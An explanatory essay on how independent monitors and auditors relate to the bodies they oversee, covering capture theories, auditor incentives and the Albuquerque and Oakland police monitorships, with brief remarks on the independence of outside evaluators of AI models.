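# Independent monitors and auditors: how their relations with the bodies they oversee change over time, and what this means for AI auditing

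## What monitors and auditors do, and who appoints them

A monitor is an outside person or team that checks, over a period, whether a body is meeting its obligations, and reports its findings. An auditor is an outside party that checks a body's claims or conduct against a standard and gives a conclusion. Judges appoint monitors for police departments and jails, prosecutors place them in companies that have broken the law, and every company listed on a stock exchange has an auditor for its accounts. An audit can take only weeks, but a monitorship usually lasts years, which is long enough for relations between the two sides to become hostile, cooperative or too friendly.

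In Global Investigations Review's *Guide to Monitorships* (2022), the lawyers Anthony Barkow and Michael Ross trace monitorships to the special masters of sixteenth-century England, who held hearings, sold property and checked accounts on a court's behalf. The modern American form grew out of lawsuits over prisons, schools and police forces, and out of the campaign against organised crime in labour unions. Between 1982 and 2004 the US Justice Department brought at least 20 civil racketeering cases against unions, and in almost all of them the court installed an outside trustee. Some of these trustees could negotiate contracts and call strikes, while others could not expel a corrupt member.

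Corporate monitors came later. Ford and Hess's 2009 study, *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?*, counted at least 44 in Justice Department settlements, nearly all from 2003 onwards. The study drew on interviews with monitors, regulators and compliance consultants, and many of the monitors thought the idea came from the union trusteeships.

### Types of overseer

An overseer's title is a poor guide to what they can do. The U.S. Department of Justice, in its policy on settlements with state and local governments, uses "monitor" for any third party who checks compliance, including people titled "trustee" or "auditor". It is more useful to ask who chose the overseer, who pays them, who reads their report and who can end their job. The table gives the usual answers, though individual agreements differ.

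| Overseer | Who appoints | Who pays | Who receives the report | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed monitor | Judge, usually from candidates the parties put forward | Overseen body | Court and parties, often the public | Judge |
| Receiver | Judge | Overseen body or its assets | Court | Judge |
| Corporate monitor under a deferred prosecution agreement | Prosecutors and company, in varying combinations | Company | Prosecutors and company, rarely the public | Prosecutors, in most agreements |
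| Assessor under a regulator's order | Company, usually with the regulator's approval | Company | Regulator and company | Company, usually with the regulator's approval |
| Commercial auditor | Company's board or shareholders | Company | Company, and investors in the case of published accounts | Company |
| Voluntary evaluator | Company, by invitation | Company, a grant-maker or the evaluator | Company first, the public if the terms allow | Either side |

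Unlike a receiver, a monitor does not take over management. A police monitor can tell the judge that a new policy falls short, but the chief still runs the department. From at least the 1960s, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, had courts appoint receivers for solvent companies. Ford and Hess report that the receivers' duties to the court made it hard to run a business enterprisingly, and that their presence hurt the company's reputation with customers and investors. The agency moved towards lighter arrangements, such as independent directors and special counsel with powers to investigate.

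Corporate monitors are often appointed as part of a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend charges while a company meets set conditions. Ford and Hess sort monitors by ambition into Advisor, Auditor, Associate and Autocrat. The monitor at Aurora Foods, a food company, was a consultant who advised on its compliance programme, the internal rules, training and checks meant to prevent lawbreaking (an Advisor). Richard Breeden, whom a court appointed at the telecoms company WorldCom after its accounting fraud, wrote a 147-page report, helped to choose and remove directors, and had a say in who bought the company (an Autocrat). Most monitors fall between these two. Auditors only verify that the company has done what it promised, while Associates also work on reform with its compliance officer and board. The written terms for Auditors and Associates look much the same, and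 Ford and Hess found that the role a monitor took depended more on the monitor's background and approach.

An assessor does narrower work, such as checking a company's data security every two years after a regulator has caught it mishandling customers' information. Commercial audits are required by law or by the company's investors, even when the company has done nothing wrong. No order requires the work of voluntary evaluators. Since 2023 several AI developers have let outside organisations test their models on this basis, and a few evaluators have worked inside the companies with access to internal systems. The developer largely sets the terms and can decline to invite a tester back, so AI testing now raises the same questions that judges and prosecutors have faced with monitors.

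### One monitorship from start to finish

In November 2012, for example, the Justice Department opened an investigation into the use of force by police in Albuquerque, New Mexico. According to *Monitoring Law Enforcement Consent Decrees*, a guide by Barge, Friedman and McGough from New York University's Policing Project, federal lawyers in such investigations ride along with officers, interview residents and commanders, read reports and watch body-camera footage. They look for a pattern across many incidents and, if they find one, usually describe it in a public letter or report. In the Albuquerque case, the government filed a court complaint on 12 November 2014, alleging a pattern of excessive force (City of Albuquerque, 2025).

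The two sides settled. Most such settlements are consent decrees, which a court adopts as its order and can enforce, if necessary by holding the city in contempt. The Albuquerque agreement covered areas including the use of force, training, misconduct investigations, supervision, recruitment and officers' health (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, 2015). The judge provisionally approved it on 17 December 2014.

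To choose a monitor, the city and the Justice Department typically invite applications together and interview the candidates, sometimes with a public forum. They then recommend one team to the judge, or send a short list, often of three, if they cannot agree. In Albuquerque, they received many applications and, after further negotiation, agreed on James Ginger of the firm Public Management Resources. Police Magazine's *Albuquerque Police Now in Compliance with DOJ-Ordered Reforms, Monitor Says* (2024) notes that paying for the outside team was part of the settlement.

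Companies often have more say. They may interview candidates, and in the three most recent agreements Ford and Hess examined, the company proposed a monitor and prosecutors kept a veto. Prosecutors tend to trust people they know. Of 40 corporate monitors on a list the Justice Department gave Congress in 2008, 30 were former government employees, including 23 former prosecutors.

The monitor then writes a work plan setting out the schedule, the documents and systems to examine, the people to interview and the tests to apply. Much of what a monitor can later find depends on this plan. Thomas Perrelli, a lawyer who has monitored Citigroup, writes in the *Guide to Monitorships* that negotiators often leave a settlement vague and expect to argue about its meaning later. If the agreement requires the monitor to "ensure" that procedures comply with the law, for example, it may be unclear whether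 the monitor should read the procedures or check whether anyone follows them. The answer matters because a monitor can confirm in an afternoon that a hotline for reporting wrongdoing exists and that staff know the number, without learning whether they are afraid to call it. Perrelli advises monitors to meet each side separately at the outset to settle such points before they cause a dispute.

Monitors then do fieldwork. In police monitoring, Barge and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which test one requirement at a time, from outcome assessments, which examine whether policing has changed on the street. A compliance review can be as simple as visiting police stations to see whether complaint forms are on the counter, or as demanding as judging whether officers' use of force was lawful. Among the company monitors Ford and Hess interviewed, some saw no need to talk to anyone below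 upper management, while others visited branch offices unannounced to reach employees before their managers could prepare them.

The overseen body often sees a draft of the report before the final version goes out. Perrelli favours this in most cases, because the company can correct mistakes and begin repairs, and the report can then describe both the fault and its remedy. One monitor told Ford and Hess that keeping the company out would be like a doctor prescribing a painkiller and never asking whether it worked. However, the company's comments could soften the findings. To guard against this, the agreement with the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb forbade the monitor to show the company his report until prosecutors had a preliminary version, and required the company to send any objections in writing to the monitor and prosecutors.

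*Monitor's First Report* (Ginger, 2015), dated 23 November, rated compliance with each area of the Albuquerque agreement at three levels. Primary compliance meant that an adequate policy existed, secondary that officers had been trained in it, and operational that they followed it in daily work. Decrees are often unclear about how many lapses a department may have and still pass, so the monitor has to set the threshold, and the two sides can argue over it for years.

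A judge decides when a police monitorship ends. Albuquerque's police department first had to stay in full compliance for two years. Ginger's team issued 21 reports, found in 2024 that the department met every requirement, and supported letting it monitor itself. The city and the Justice Department then asked the judge to close the case, and he did so on 12 May 2025, as the City of Albuquerque's *It's Official* (2025) announced. Corporate monitorships usually last 18 to 36 months and tend to end on the date set in the agreement. Perrelli has seen companies try to "wait out" the monitor in the final year. Ford and Hess add that prosecutors, unlike regulators with their own examiners, have no routine way to check on the company afterwards.

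### Access, independence, capture and publication control

Access means what the overseer may see, test and copy, and whom it may speak to. An honest overseer can still miss problems in the places it isn't allowed to see. Deitch (2021), in *But Who Oversees the Overseers?*, found that bodies overseeing US prisons and jails often lack unfettered entry to the facilities, adequate money and protection from political pressure. In companies, the dispute is often about whether the company's lawyer may sit in on interviews. Perrelli would let the parties negotiate that for current staff, but holds that a monitor must be able to meet whistleblowers without the company knowing.

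Independence is freedom from the overseen body's influence over appointment, pay, methods, conclusions and publication. A driving examiner employed by a driving school, who could lose the job for failing its pupils, would not be independent even if every mark were fair. The overseen body pays the overseer in almost every row of the table, so payment alone cannot be the test of independence. The University of Medicine and Dentistry of New Jersey had no power to restrain its monitor, Herbert Stern, who billed it $5.8 million after six months. That was more than the university had allegedly overcharged Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Pay seems more dangerous where the payer also decides whether the overseer works again. Compliance consultants told Ford and Hess that monitors hoping for another appointment might be lenient with the company, while monitors said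 that their professional reputation kept them honest. Neither group offered evidence beyond its own impressions.

An overseer is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the body it oversees. This can happen without bribery, as the overseer gradually stops noticing the body's misconduct. Ford and Hess point to monitors' natural tendency to see the company as a client and to want to add value for it.

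Publication control is the overseen body's power to approve, redact or block what the overseer publishes. A hotel has this power when its manager picks which guest reviews go on the website. Reports can also be secret because prosecutors or monitors want them to be. Most of the monitors Ford and Hess interviewed preferred confidential reports because they thought employees talk more freely when what they say will not be made public. But other monitors cannot learn from a confidential report, and the public cannot check it. In Albuquerque, the monitor's reports were public, but a clause in the agreement kept his records and his communications with the parties from public inspection. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico had to clarify how that clause fitted with the state's public records law.

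### Good relations and effective oversight

An overseer may get on well or badly with the body it oversees, and in either case it may or may not still find and report faults.

The Albuquerque monitorship was openly hostile for part of its term. ABQ.news covered a report in which Ginger found that the department had mishandled most of 86 misconduct cases. Some in the department and its union complained that he kept changing the criteria and exaggerated small problems. Ginger called these complaints excuses and said the department did not want to discipline officers for excessive force. The faults he found still reached the judge, though an overseer whom nobody will talk to may find very little.

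The Bristol-Myers Squibb case is harder to interpret. Its monitor, Frederick Lacey, was first the company's own adviser. His final report praised an "outstanding global compliance program". A few months later the company paid more than $515 million to settle new allegations about drug pricing and marketing, and some of that conduct dated from his time as monitor. Lacey had earlier recommended removing the chief executive who hired him, which is evidence against capture. The original agreement also arose from manipulated sales and earnings, so he may not have been looking hard at how the company marketed its drugs.

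Friendly relations can help an overseer learn what is happening inside an organization. One monitor told Ford and Hess that people inside the company were "hungry to talk". Problems start when the overseer helps produce the work it has to judge. Barge and colleagues expect police monitors to give advice, but warn that a monitor who dictates the wording of a policy or designs the training may no longer be able to judge the results impartially.

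New Mexico PBS's *The 11-Year Police Reform Effort in Albuquerque Should Not End* reports that Albuquerque's police department met its benchmarks more regularly from 2022, while police shootings in the city stayed high. The department may have improved in ways that shootings, which have many causes, do not capture. The benchmarks may have rewarded policies and training more than conduct, or the monitor may have grown more lenient. His ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations, so telling them apart requires a measure that he did not produce.

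## What theory predicts about repeated contact

Some scholars of regulation and accounting expect an overseer that deals with the same body for years to become more lenient, while others expect the two sides to learn to cooperate. Most of them had government agencies or accounting firms in mind, so their arguments apply to court monitors and AI evaluators only where the incentives are similar.

### Capture with age, or from the start

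In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a life cycle of American regulatory commissions. A public campaign against some abuse leads to a new law and a new commission. The young commission is zealous but inexperienced, and the companies it faces are well funded. Once the law has passed, the public and politicians turn to other matters, and the commission deals mainly with the companies and wants their goodwill. In old age it protects the industry and its own routines, until a scandal renews public attention. In this account, contact does harm largely because everyone else has stopped paying attention. A police monitor whose reports only the chief reads would be in a similar position.

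The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "regulation is acquired by the industry" and mostly serves it. He did not think a regulator's age had much to do with this. An industry can offer political parties votes and money in return for favourable rules, while each rule costs an ordinary citizen too little to be worth fighting. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

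Stigler thought criticising the railway commission for favouring railways was as pointless as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He wanted reformers to change the commission's political support and "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". If he is right, replacing an overseer every few years achieves little, because the successor faces the same incentives. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now associate the idea with it. Stigler's theory fits monitors less well than the agencies he studied, because those agencies could give an industry higher prices and protection from rivals, while a monitor can offer little more than a good report and an early end to the monitoring.

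In Weingast's (1978) model, politicians back whichever side wins them votes. Producers dominate an agency while the public ignores it, but a captured agency can recover once people start voting on the issue again. Something like this happened at the US Environmental Protection Agency. According to Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), its enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had fallen by 1982 to 27 per cent of their 1977 peak. After a backlash, they were 30 per cent above the 1977 level in 1984. Ageing alone cannot explain a fall and a recovery within seven years.

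### Closeness and formal penalties

The sociologist Donald Black argued in 1976 that people use the law less against those they are close to. Someone who would call the police about a stranger's noisy party might knock on a friend's door instead. Black's term for how close people are is relational distance. Applied to overseers, his theory predicts fewer formal penalties when the two sides know each other well.

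Grabosky and Braithwaite (1986), in *Of Manners Gentle*, tested this on 96 Australian business regulators, from mine inspectorates to the tax office. They interviewed senior officials, mostly during 1984, and counted the convictions each agency won over about three years. None of the nine agencies that oversaw 50 or fewer companies had prosecuted anyone, while the median for agencies that oversaw more than 1,000 was 30.5 convictions. The median was 0.5 for agencies whose inspectors regularly dealt with the same companies and 15 for agencies whose inspectors did not.

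The effect of regular contact, however, vanished when Grabosky and Braithwaite adjusted for the size of the companies as well as the size of the agency, although adjusting for agency size alone had made it stronger. The sixteen agencies that dealt mainly with big business all had inspectors in regular contact with the same companies, and they hardly ever prosecuted. Among the other agencies, the median was 35.5 convictions per 100 staff with regular contact and 37 without. The Reserve Bank of Australia never prosecuted a trading bank, but the data cannot show whether this was because its officials knew the bankers or because the banks were powerful opponents. The link between overseeing few companies and prosecuting rarely did persist, so Black's theory still had some support.

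Two capture predictions did worse. Agencies that recruited inspectors from the industry prosecuted less, but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for agency size. There was also no clear difference between agencies founded before and after 1970, which counts against Bernstein's life cycle theory. This is a weak test, though, because it compares different agencies at one time instead of following the same agencies as they age.

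Convictions are also a rough measure of good oversight, because a mine inspector who persuades a manager to shore up a roof has prevented an accident without securing a conviction. Grabosky and Braithwaite did not judge whether closeness was desirable, and thought it might help regulators get results by persuasion.

### Cooperation backed by penalties

Braithwaite later worked with the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres on how a regulator could get those results without becoming soft. They built on the political scientist John Scholz's use of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here the company can comply or evade, and the regulator can persuade or punish.

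Repeated meetings can make cooperation the better choice for a company. Suppose that it gets 2 points in each round in which both sides cooperate. If it evades the rules while the regulator still trusts it, it gets 3 points once, and then 1 point a round because the regulator has started to punish. Evasion gains it one point now but loses it one in every later round, so cooperating earns more points if the chance of another round is always more than half. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend that a regulator start by cooperating, punish evasion promptly, and forgive the company once it complies, a strategy known as tit-for-tat.

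The regulator needs penalties that it would actually use. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air cannot credibly threaten to do so over a minor breach. Ayres and Braithwaite propose a pyramid of responses that begins with persuasion and rises through warning letters, fines and prosecution to the suspension and then the loss of a licence. They expect that the more severe the top of the pyramid, the more cases regulators will settle at the bottom. Most monitors have no such pyramid. A police monitor needs a judge willing to act on its reports, and a voluntary evaluator of AI systems can often turn only to the public, if the terms allow publication.

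A friendly manner can also help inspectors get information. While researching coal mines and nursing homes, Braithwaite saw managers take inspectors aside to complain that head office would not pay for some safety measure. The managers showed them the problem and the files that proved it, hoping for an order that would force head office to spend the money. An inspector who never ordered anything would have been no use to them, and inspectors who behaved like police officers learned little. John Braithwaite has kept to this view. In *Why regulators need to get back on the beat* (2023), published by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, he and Valerie Braithwaite urge regulators to reverse a move away from in-person work that worsened during the COVID-19 pandemic.

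The conditions that help cooperation also help corruption. Regular meetings let each side find out whether it can trust the other with a corrupt bargain, and a bribed official can collect repeatedly. Ayres and Braithwaite note that police corruption is more common in squads that deal with the same gamblers and drug traffickers for years than in work on burglaries or murders. Agencies usually respond by rotating inspectors, but then neither side expects to meet the other again, so both have less to gain from cooperating. A company also has more reason to bribe an inspector who might otherwise punish it, and there were hints in the Australian data that corruption was more likely where an agency combined close cooperation with regular penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite call this evidence highly speculative, but it is awkward for their own recommendation.

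They propose bringing in a third party, an arrangement they call tripartism. This might be a trade union in workplace safety, or an environmental group in pollution control. It would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and have the same power as the regulator to take the company to court. A union that has read the inspector's file can expose an inspector who lets the company off. Public reports alone, like those in Albuquerque, give outsiders much less access and power.

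The third party could itself be captured. Ayres and Braithwaite would let rival groups compete for the seat, so that a union or charity that grew too close to the company could lose it. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that they underrate the many subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence. Competition for the seat is also unlikely where few outsiders have the expertise or the money to take it.

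### Future fees from one client

Ayres and Braithwaite concentrate on what the overseen body stands to lose when relations break down, while the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo examined in 1981 what the auditor stands to lose. The first audit of a company is expensive because the auditor has to learn how the business and its records work. In later years the same auditor can do the job more cheaply than a newcomer and earn a margin on it. Accounting firms compete for these later profits by bidding low for the first audit, a practice known as low-balling. DeAngelo argued that the expected profits can compromise the auditor, because the client can take them away by changing auditors. The early discount does not itself do so, because the auditor has already spent that money.

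A simple calculation in the spirit of DeAngelo's argument, with invented figures, shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose an auditor has found a serious misstatement and must decide whether to report it. Let m be the yearly margin on the client's work and δ the discount factor, meaning the value today of a dollar due in a year. Let q be the chance that an adverse report loses the client, p the chance that concealment comes to light, and R the cost to the auditor if it does. A client who stays indefinitely is worth δm + δ²m + δ³m and so on, which adds up to δm/(1−δ). An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly when

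p·R > q·δm/(1−δ)

With m = $1 million and δ = 0.9, the future work is worth $9 million. If q, the chance that the client dismisses an honest auditor, is 0.5, honesty costs the auditor $4.5 million on average. If p, the chance that concealment is exposed, is 0.1, exposure must cost the auditor more than $45 million for honesty to be more profitable. If only one more year of work is at stake, exposure must cost more than $4.5 million. If the client cannot dismiss the auditor, q is zero and the auditor no longer has this financial reason to conceal, however large the fee.

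The risk of losing other clients can supply the missing deterrent. Each client of this size is worth $9 million, so the auditor would report honestly if exposure would drive away more than five others. DeAngelo argued similarly that large accounting firms should be harder to pressure than small ones. Arruñada's *Audit Quality* (2000) treats the spread of fees across many clients as the main private safeguard of honest auditing. *Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study of how auditors' local offices treat their larger clients, offers some support. Among companies that might be in financial distress, the larger clients were more likely to receive a warning about their survival, whereas simple dependence on fees would suggest the opposite. An evaluator with only two or three possible clients, as in the testing of the most advanced AI models, has much less of this protection.

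The calculation leaves out the need for access. An auditor whom nobody can dismiss still needs documents and interviews, and the company can be slow to provide them. An unpaid evaluator can feel the same pressure to protect future access that a paid auditor feels to protect future fees. The calculation also leaves out learning. The auditor in the example has already found the misstatement, but a newcomer might have missed it, so short terms have a drawback that the formula does not include. Finally, the calculation omits sympathy, which could stop an auditor from seeing a misstatement at all.

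The prospect of a long relationship therefore has opposite effects in the two models. It gives a company a reason to keep complying, but it also gives an auditor more to lose by reporting a fault. A fixed end date reduces the pressure on the auditor but weakens the company's reason to comply, which fits Perrelli's observation that some companies try to wait out a monitor in the final year. A fixed term works better if a court or regulator can still punish the company after the overseer has left.

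### Bias without a bribe

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, doubt that most auditors ever make such a calculation. People with a stake in a conclusion tend to look for evidence that supports it and judge contrary evidence more harshly, while believing they are being fair. Moore and colleagues call the gradual result moral seduction.

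Researchers have described how an auditor could come to join a client's cover-up over four years. In the first year, the auditor lets the client keep an accounting practice that is only just permissible. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and the auditor ignores it because objecting would mean having to explain the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor approves accounts that plainly break the rules, hoping that the client will correct the problem before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are hiding the violations together. At each point, speaking out would disappoint people the auditor works with every day and bring an immediate penalty, while exposure remains uncertain and distant.

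The usual form of an audit makes this easier. Auditors mostly approve or reject accounts that the company has prepared, and people are more willing to accept someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves. Moore and colleagues propose that auditors make their own assessments instead. A police monitor who only reviews the department's verdicts on its officers' use of force could likewise accept slanted verdicts more readily than they would reach them on their own.

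If they are right, harsher punishment for fraud will do little, because raising R in the formula has no effect on auditors who do not think they are concealing anything. Moore and colleagues criticise hearings that the Securities and Exchange Commission held in 2000, in which commissioners looked for an email or memo that would prove corrupt intent. An auditor with an unconscious bias would not write one. But this makes the theory hard to check in any one case, since both biased and unbiased auditors could leave files with no such evidence.

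Laboratory work gives it some support. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party swayed people's private judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. In *Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing*, eighty experienced auditors given a hypothetical case were reluctant to issue a warning for fear of pushing the client into bankruptcy. The study treats this as unintentional bias, but an auditor could easily be aware of such a fear, so this evidence is less clear.

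Moore and colleagues recommend that a company hire an accounting firm for a fixed period, perhaps five years, without the power to fire it, and then switch to another. The auditors could not sell the company other services or take jobs there. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on compulsory rotation is mixed. They also discuss a proposal by the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen, in which companies buy insurance against errors in their accounts and the insurer hires the auditor. The insurer would pay for any errors, so it would want a strict auditor.

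The accounting researcher Mark Nelson replied that the profession deserved trust and that reform should wait for more data. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, answered that doing nothing was riskier. Their case for separating auditors from clients' money is stronger than their case that rotation will remove the bias. The four-year story does not depend on a fee, however. A court monitor with a secure post who approved a weak policy in the first year would also have to admit a mistake to criticize it in the third. Protection from dismissal would not solve that problem, but replacing the monitor might.

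### Observations that would tell the theories apart

Several of these theories predict that an overseer will report fewer faults the longer they stay. The timing of changes in findings could help to tell the theories apart. In the fee calculation, a client who may stay indefinitely is worth as much in the tenth year as in the second, so the pressure to overlook faults does not grow. Under a fixed term with no prospect of renewal, that pressure shrinks as the end approaches, and findings should become harsher. Moral seduction predicts that findings will soften over time, because past approvals accumulate, and that the number of faults reported will jump when a new overseer arrives. Stigler's theory gives no reason to expect a jump, since the newcomer would answer to the same interests.

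As with the Albuquerque ratings, a fall in findings may mean that the body has improved, so researchers need a backcheck, a second, independent measurement of the same conduct. Studies that only compare short and long relationships can also mislead, because bodies with little to hide may keep their overseers longer.

A change of payer gives a sharper test if the overseer and the overseen body stay the same. Researchers have tried changing how pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat are paid. If money drives leniency, findings should change soon after the payer does, but if relational distance matters more, they should change little while the same people keep meeting. If moral seduction is the cause, the change should fall in between, because a new payer removes the auditor's interest in pleasing the client but not the wish to defend earlier decisions.

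To see whether access affects findings, researchers can compare what overseers could see, and whom they could interview, before and after a critical report. If access shrinks and findings then fall, the overseer may be just as strict but able to see less. If findings fall while access stays the same, fees or sympathy become more likely explanations. Steady access is weak evidence on its own, because overseers who soften their criticism in advance may never lose access. Comparing their drafts and working notes with the published reports could reveal this softening.

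## Case histories of court monitors over police and jails

Federal judges oversaw the police department in Oakland, California, for 23 years, longer than any other police department in the United States. Robert Warshaw, a retired police chief from Rochester, New York, was the monitor for more than 16 of those years. Relations with the monitors went from indifference to open hostility and ended with speeches of thanks in court. The court record shows fairly well what happened before each change.

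### Oakland, 2003 to 2012

In 2000, a rookie officer reported that a group of colleagues who called themselves the Riders were beating and framing people in West Oakland, a mostly Black area. According to ABC News' *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026), prosecutors charged four officers. One fled, and prosecutors won no convictions against the other three. Two civil rights lawyers, Jim Chanin and John Burris, sued the city on behalf of 119 people. The city paid nearly $11 million and in January 2003 agreed to carry out 51 reforms, called tasks, under an outside monitor. Many of the tasks concerned how the department investigated complaints against its own officers. The agreement allowed five years, with a possible two-year extension.

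At the last hearing in 2026, Chanin exaggerated when he recalled that in the first nine years the city and its police "did absolutely nothing, hoping we would go away" (KTVU, *Judge ends federal oversight over Oakland PD after 23 years*). The city had met a number of the requirements by 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge takes control of Oakland police reform efforts* (2012). But it had not made the reforms most likely to expose misconduct, which were to build an early warning system to detect problem officers, overhaul internal affairs and begin analysing data for signs of racial profiling.

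The city had little to lose by waiting. The monitor had no power to give orders, and the monitoring team cost about $800,000 a year, which is little compared with a big-city police budget. In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, the city was evading and nobody had moved on to punishment.

Warshaw became the second monitor in January 2010 and was openly critical. Early in 2012 the judge, Thelton Henderson, required the chief to consult him before many major decisions. City officials objected in statements to the court that November, which the San Francisco Chronicle described in *Oakland Leaders* (2014). Sean Whent, then deputy chief, complained that Warshaw's team had marked the department down over a shooting that its own review board had found unjustified, because the board had given the wrong reason. Whent also objected that Warshaw wanted the department to analyse its data on traffic stops,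 when the settlement only required it to collect them. Whent had a point about the settlement's wording, and he noted that the judge had indicated as much, but a department has to analyse such data to find racial profiling in them.

The city administrator, Deanna Santana, also complained of vague instructions and too few visits, and accused Warshaw of making sexual advances to her. Henderson later cleared him.

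### The threat of a receiver

On 4 October 2012 Chanin and Burris asked Henderson to appoint a receiver. After nine years of delay, the city reached a deal with them in about two months. They jointly proposed a "compliance director" instead, who could spend up to $250,000 at a time and discipline, demote or remove the chief. According to a news report reposted by the police union's lawyers, Rains Lucia Stern St. Phalle & Silver, the city agreed partly because it wanted to reduce Warshaw's power.

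It had the opposite effect. Henderson appointed Thomas Frazier, a retired police commissioner, as director in March 2013, and within a year decided that having both a director and a monitor was wasteful. The *Order Modifying Compliance Oversight Model* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 12 February 2014) transferred all of Frazier's powers to Warshaw, for additional pay that Henderson expected to stay under $150,000 a year. Warshaw now both directed and assessed the reforms, a sharper form of the conflict that Barge and colleagues warn about.

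Chanin has given two accounts of what moved the department. In *Police Oversight Figures Share Recollections of OPD’s Troubling Past* (Yassin 2026), he says the motion for a receiver was the only thing that worked. KTVU reports that he credited Whent, who became chief in 2013 and began "taking us seriously". The accounts are compatible, but the first suggests that courts should threaten receivership sooner, and the second that Oakland was lucky in its choice of chief. The threat seems to me the better explanation for the settlement, because the city settled before Whent was in charge. I can't tell from the record whether the threat or the new chief better explains the steadier progress afterwards.

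Relations improved faster than results did. Whent told the Chronicle in 2014 that things were better than in 2012 and that he expected full compliance by the end of the year, but it took twelve more years.

### Setbacks and two dismissed chiefs

Some of the delay came from reforms that did not last. Task 2 requires the department to finish at least 85 per cent of its misconduct investigations within 180 days. This task was not actively monitored from 2015 until July 2019, when Warshaw's team found the department out of compliance. The decline may have begun well before then.

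In 2016 a scandal broke over officers' sexual exploitation of a teenage girl. According to the East Bay Express' *Oakland City Council Questions Need for Court-Appointed Police Monitor, Delays Renewing Contracts*, council members asked why a monitor who cost about $1 million a year had not known of it earlier. The question is fair to ask of any overseer who works mainly from the overseen body's own files.

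The next dispute was over who controlled discipline. In 2018 officers shot and killed Joshua Pawlik, a homeless man. The chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, decided that none of them should be fired and reduced some of the penalties her commanders had recommended. Warshaw called her view "disappointing and myopic" (KQED) and overruled her. The city fired five officers, who appealed and won.

The Police Commission, a civilian body that voters created in 2016, dismissed Kirkpatrick in 2020 with the mayor's approval. She called for a federal investigation of Warshaw. A jury later found that the city had wrongfully dismissed her for reporting wrongdoing at the commission, and she received $1.5 million (KTVU, *Oakland to pay ousted police chief Anne Kirkpatrick $1.5M*). The verdict is therefore not evidence about the monitor.

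By May 2022 the department was doing well enough for Henderson's successor, William Orrick, to begin a one-year trial period before release. Then the city, at Warshaw's behest, hired a law firm to examine how internal affairs had handled a sergeant who had hit a parked car and driven off, and had later fired his gun in a police lift and thrown the shell casing off a bridge. The firm reported in January 2023 that investigators had covered up for the sergeant. It also blamed the chief, LeRonne Armstrong, for approving the file without reading it, and described some of his answers as not credible. Armstrong publicly accused Warshaw of inventing a crisis to keep his contract. The mayor, Sheng Thao, dismissed Armstrong in February, and the trial period went on for more than three years.

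The findings about the department have held up better than those about the chief. Even Armstrong (2024), in *Complaint for Damages*, his lawsuit against the city, accepts that the firm documented misconduct by the sergeant and a captain who tried to protect him. But Maria Rivera, a retired judge who heard Armstrong's appeal, concluded that the evidence did not support the firm's case against him. Burris, who had sued the department in 2000, agreed with her and told KQED that the dismissal had set reform back.

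A federal judge ruled that Thao could lawfully dismiss Armstrong, partly because his attacks on the monitor undermined her administration's work with the monitor, according to Courthouse News' *Judge foils ex-Oakland police chief’s latest attempt at unlawful termination lawsuit*. The ruling protects the monitor's position, but it also gives later chiefs a reason to be polite about a monitor in public whatever they think of his findings. Public politeness after 2023 is therefore weak evidence of good relations.

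Orrick himself wrote in a 2023 order that he was "wrestling with the utility" of the court's role after 20 years. The order appears in the Independent Monitor for the Oakland Police Department's *Sixth NSA Sustainability Period Report* (2023). Meanwhile the investigations were getting slower. Chanin and Burris give the figures in the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), a filing by lawyers for all the parties. In late 2022 the department finished all of its most serious cases on time. The share then fell to between 85 and 89 per cent, then to 84, and to 64 in the report of November 2025. Warshaw's team had warned of the decline for years, but warnings alone had as little effect as they had before 2012.

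### Full compliance, a slip and the end

In May 2026 Warshaw reported that the department met all 51 tasks for the first time, and he gave much of the credit to the new mayor, Barbara Lee. But ABC7 Bay Area's *Oakland police on track to exit federal oversight by September, judge says* (2026) notes that nobody had assessed many of the tasks for years, because the department had completed them long before. One of the last three tasks concerned racial disparities in discipline, and Warshaw approved it based on preliminary data while the department was still working on its full analysis.

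Weeks before the final hearing, the monitor reported that the department had slipped below the 85 per cent benchmark, finishing 83 per cent of its most serious investigations on time in the first three months of 2026. The November report had covered 53 such cases, and in a group that size two percentage points is about one case. Chanin called the result a 17 per cent failure rate. The chief, James Beere, answered that many of the cases were complicated shootings and that he would not sacrifice quality to meet a deadline.

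Chanin and Burris first wanted the case to continue for another year, with the Police Commission in the lead. At the hearing on 29 September 2026 they dropped their objections, and Orrick ended the case, saying it was important for the court to "get out of the way". The police union's lawyer recalled that he and the two civil rights lawyers had once been "arch enemies", and praised their persistence. Warshaw, who almost never spoke in public, talked for 15 minutes and thanked nearly everyone.

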